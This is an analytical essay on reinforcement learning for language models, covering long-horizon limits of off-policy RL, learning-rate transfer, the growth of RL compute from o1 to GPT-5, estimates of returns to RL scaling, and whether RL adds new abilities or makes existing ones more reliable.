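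Park and his colleagues tested this on simulated tasks such as mazes and block puzzles, some of them more than 1,000 steps long. They supplied up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual amount, and made sure the data were sufficient to solve the tasks. None of four standard methods solved them all, and performance often levelled off far below the optimum. Larger models, longer training and different hyperparameters didn't help. Only methods that shortened the chain, such as the ten-step targets in the example, made a substantial difference, improving both final performance and learning speed.

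These results are good evidence that long tasks are hard for off-policy RL, but Q-learning doesn't explain all of them. One of the four methods imitates the actions in the data, and another, contrastive RL, learns which situations follow from which. Neither builds its targets from its own estimates in the way Park describes, so their failures must have some other cause.

According to d'Oleire Uquillas in *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, RL networks have typically had two to five layers, and most attempts to add more brought no benefit. Researchers in Princeton and Warsaw used contrastive RL to train much deeper networks. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face planting to parkour* reports that a simulated humanoid learned to walk upright with 16 layers and to vault over walls with 256, and that the method beat other goal-reaching methods on 8 of 10 tasks.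 Park had named contrastive RL as one possible way around the problem. The humanoid results support his broader claim that a different learning objective may be needed before more compute helps, but they don't show that the method can handle tasks of any length.

If Park is right, better hyperparameters won't make Q-learning work on long tasks, and carrying them over accurately from small runs would only reproduce the same plateau with more compute.

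### Is there a muP for RL on language models?

Nobody seems to have published a test of muP-style learning rate transfer in RL on language models, whereas Lingle's sweep tested it in pretraining.

Researchers still tune each model separately. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) searched for the best GRPO learning rate for every combination of starting model and optimiser, using models of 1.2 to 4 billion parameters. For the two larger models, it tested rates as little as a factor of 1.4 apart near the optimum. Such a search is affordable at that size but would be very expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

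A poorly chosen RL setting can greatly reduce a model's performance. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that completed 49.1% of its web tasks before RL. A moderate learning rate lowered this by 15 points, and a high one reduced it to zero. The only rates that did no harm were too small to change the agent's behaviour. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, so the failure carried over to a larger model in this case.

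In the same experiments, larger groups of rollouts made the agent collapse sooner at a high learning rate, which seems to contradict the advice to raise the rate as batches grow. Adam may be part of the reason. When gradients are less noisy, Adam's steps point more consistently in one direction, so the weights move further at the same learning rate. This extra movement helps if the rate was low but does damage if it was already too high.

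There is some reason to expect muP to transfer learning rates across widths in RL too, since a wider layer still sums more weight changes at once. But Kosson and colleagues found that muP's lower learning rates matter mainly at the start of pretraining, and RL begins long after that. If their finding extends to RL, muP may add little. Its arithmetic also assumes that Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate, which can fail when gradients are as tiny as MiniMax's were.

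A rule for RL would also have to cover settings that pretraining doesn't have, such as clipping limits. muP cannot be used to predict the tenfold difference between the GSPO limits that worked for the Qwen team and those that worked for Khatri and colleagues.

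## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning is owed to compute?

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. Over the next year, developers multiplied the compute they spent on RL, and their models became much better at mathematics and programming. The added compute may not explain all of this improvement, because the method was also new and its results depended on the pretrained models that developers applied it to.

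### How fast the spending grew

DeepSeek has disclosed more than most laboratories. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero trained on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. During that training, the model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Khatri and colleagues estimate that the run used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives about 5% because it counts all 147,000 GPU-hours that went into R1-Zero and the finished R1.

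Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* gives a much higher figure of about 20%. That estimate comes from an earlier issue of Epoch AI's newsletter and assumes that the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens during RL. DeepSeek's published settings show that R1-Zero could not have written that many. Its training had 10,400 updates of 512 rollouts each, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 after that. Even if every rollout had reached the limit, the total would have been only 211 billion tokens, or about 2% of pretraining compute at the same compute per token.

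OpenAI then used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, almost certainly meaning RL compute, and released it about four months later. Khatri and colleagues describe a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a coding model trained with 20 times as much RL as its predecessor, starting from the same pretrained model.

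| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ FLOPs | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA) | about 10²³ FLOPs | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 | no absolute figure | about equal, according to a chart from xAI |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | 20 times its predecessor's | all post-training together exceeds pretraining |

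The first two figures, both Epoch AI estimates, look low partly because those models had already learned from solutions written by other reasoning models, and the figures leave out the compute that went into those other models. The share also depends on the size of the base model, so a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean a large RL run.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates how much this extra compute improved performance in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot the AIME score against compute on a logarithmic scale, over about a 100-fold range. In the first, the score rises from about 33% to 66% as compute for RL training increases, and in the second, it rises from about 20% to 80% as the model uses more compute to answer (inference compute).

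A gain of 33 points from a 100-fold increase in RL compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 60/16.5, or about 3.6, tenfold increases, which is a factor of about 4,300. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, or 15 points per tenfold increase, which gives four tenfold increases, or a factor of 10,000. The two estimates differ mostly because of rounding. Scores can't keep rising in a straight line, and an S-shaped curve through the same two points gives a factor of about 11,000.

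In a later OpenAI chart covering the training of both o1 and o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88% as training compute grows by four powers of ten. The same calculations give factors of 7,400 with a straight line and 4,500 with an S-shaped curve. Ord's figure of 10,000 therefore describes these charts reasonably well, though it is a little high.

Such poor returns were tolerable while RL used little compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute. Once RL matches pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5-fold. Ord concludes that the period when RL could be scaled up with little added compute is nearly over. He estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute. That estimate is much less certain, because it also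 requires converting pretraining compute into inference compute, based partly on research on board games.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord reads his slopes from a few points on charts that don't give absolute compute figures. Both RL curves also come from versions of a single mathematics competition. Ord offers some evidence from other tests, on which GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. That reduction would fit a tenfold increase in RL compute, but he infers the increase from the pattern, so it can't be used to confirm the pattern.

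Epoch AI also objects that better methods can make the curve steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of a GRPO recipe. If OpenAI doubled its slope, the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so this only illustrates how sensitive the estimate is. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the cost, and that developers have probably improved it since, largely with better and more varied tasks. Ord's estimate therefore describes the gain from more compute under OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025, which helped determine the slope.

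### Training compute and answering compute

RL also teaches a model to write much longer answers, which take more compute each time someone uses it. Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was probably built on. With answers of the same length, the newer model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning for about 30 times as many tokens.

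Longer answers help only if the model can use the extra tokens well. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, on mathematics competitions from 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of the problems with an average of 8,793 tokens, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem used more tokens than R1 but barely improved the result. On AIME, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one answer. RL is therefore a way to spend training compute that also makes extra compute useful when the model answers.

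The cost of answering also falls quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, though benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models that learned from larger ones.

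### What was reasoning worth in pretraining compute?

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate this in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025. They proceed in four steps:

1. Collect the benchmark scores and training compute of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from pretraining compute.
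3. Take a reasoning model's score and read off how much pretraining compute a model without reasoning training would need to match it.
4. Divide this by the compute used to train the model that the reasoning model probably started from.

The estimated gain of o1 over GPT-4o was a factor of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Across several models and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, so nearly all of this gain came from using compute differently.

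Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning training may be a bigger advance than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That would fit the 2024 estimate of 7.2 for the Transformer but not Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 352. The gain varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement, and scores on one test of guessing where a photograph was taken hardly improved.

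For the Claude models, they attribute about half of the gain to training and half to longer answers. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each half is a factor of about 3.2, because the two multiply. But even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Some of the half credited to training therefore came from longer answers, which brings their result closer to Ord's.

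The estimate depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model started from, and the curves are based on few data points. The estimate also includes the compute the model uses to answer, so a larger token budget can make the same training look more valuable. The factor of 10 is best read as the combined effect of a new method, a little more training compute and much more inference compute.

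### GPT-5 as a test of scale alone

In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Edelman, Denain and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many tasks, including coding. This suggests that larger training runs are not the only source of progress. As a rough illustration, they suppose that GPT-4.5 might have taken $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new RL methods, the same $2 million of post-training could reach that performance from a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain.

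This counts against the claim that total training compute determines performance, but it doesn't show that scaling had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its pretraining compute predicts. OpenAI seems to have found a cheaper way to improve its models, which also involved scaling, in this case of RL.

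The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. A larger model may have written some of GPT-5's training data, which would add to the total. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and training tasks to apply as much RL to a model the size of GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI's limited knowledge of how to scale RL restricted how much compute it could use.

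Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and may be related to it, though o1 came out five months after the estimated turning point.

### Why the base model matters

RL can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one, and under GRPO a group of attempts that all fail provides no learning signal. R1-Zero started with an average AIME score of 15.6%. At that success rate, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one correct answer. If a model succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts, just 0.16% of groups would contain one, so the model would need almost 600 times as many attempts to get the same number of such groups. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would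 generate about 100 million tokens for each correct answer.

In DeepSeek's early work, RL brought no meaningful improvement on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. RL worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek concluded that its effectiveness depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

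Others have trained small models successfully, so size isn't the whole explanation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects several of these results, which the table combines with DeepSeek's own.

| Starting model | Parameters | Further training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math | 7 billion | RL | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7 billion | RL | 43.3% |
| MiMo | 7 billion | RL | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | RL | 47.0% |
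| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | Imitating solutions written with R1 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | RL | 77.9% |

The scores for the three 7-billion-parameter models differ by more than a factor of two, and the best of them beats a model more than four times its size. Their developers used different RL recipes and tasks, so pretraining can't explain all of the difference. However, Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss of Cursor's next coding model improved its performance after RL, and Khatri and colleagues found that the larger Scout model had a higher performance ceiling. Forethought therefore thinks the value of RL probably grows with scale, but considers the evidence inconclusive.

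The 32-billion-parameter model that imitated about 800,000 solutions from a stronger model did much better than the one that went through more than 10,000 steps of its own RL. The imitation itself took little compute, but the solutions existed only because DeepSeek had already trained a much larger model.

Reinforcement learning often adds less than developers claim when a model has already been trained to imitate a stronger one. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several RL-trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate R1. Most showed no statistically significant improvement over the starting model, including one whose developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks.

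### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model's average is 96% and the trained model's is 50%.

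In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that their RL-trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that RL mostly made models more likely to find solutions the base models could already reach.

NVIDIA researchers challenged this with ProRL, a longer run on a more varied set of tasks, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues describe their own largest run, of 7,400 steps, as 3.5 times as long as ProRL, which implies that ProRL had about 2,100 steps. The NVIDIA researchers reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. This result and the one it challenged may both be right if short runs mainly sharpen existing abilities and longer ones extend them. But ProRL's starting model had already learned to reason by imitating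 R1, so the two studies also differ in the kind of model they applied RL to.

A high pass@k score can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model that eventually gives the correct number may not have found a valid solution, and researchers have to read its reasoning to check.

Unlike Yue and colleagues, Epoch AI argues in its 2026 reply to Ord that RL lets models complete tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. It cites as an example many of the long software tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes a position in between. It expects post-training to be limited to bringing out existing abilities mainly when the training is light.

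On long tasks, it becomes hard to distinguish greater reliability from a new ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of the time. RL that raised the rate from 90% to 99% would appear to a user to have added a new ability, even though it taught the model no new step. Matching that gain through repeated attempts would take an enormous amount of compute and a reliable way to recognise a success.

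### Can method, RL compute and pretraining be separated?

A researcher can measure the effect of the base model, the training method or the amount of RL compute by holding the other two fixed. Khatri and colleagues measured the effect of RL compute by extending a run with the same model and recipe, and the effect of method by comparing loss functions on one model. Developers rarely change only one thing between the models they release.

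The step from o1 to o3 comes closest to a test of RL compute at the frontier. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that most of the improvement came from more, and possibly better, RL. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from GPT-4o, which would rule out a better base model as an explanation. But Redwood Research thinks o3 probably started from the newer GPT-4.1. OpenAI probably also had to build many new training tasks, which are hard to place in any of the three categories. Spending on them looks like compute if AI systems generate the tasks, but is closer to buying data if people write them by hand.

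Redwood Research also judges that most progress in the two years to May 2025 came from better algorithms, and that a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods would not be much worse than o3. This is an informed guess in which Redwood counts the RL method as an algorithmic gain, even though later models needed much more compute to benefit fully from it.

R1-Zero shows why it would be misleading to assign percentages of the gain to algorithms and compute. Its base model scored 15.6% on AIME without RL, and DeepSeek's smaller models gained almost nothing from RL. The 62-point improvement required V3's pretraining, a working RL method, and enough compute to run it. The RL stage added only 3.75% to the compute, but that figure can't be used to calculate how much each factor contributed.
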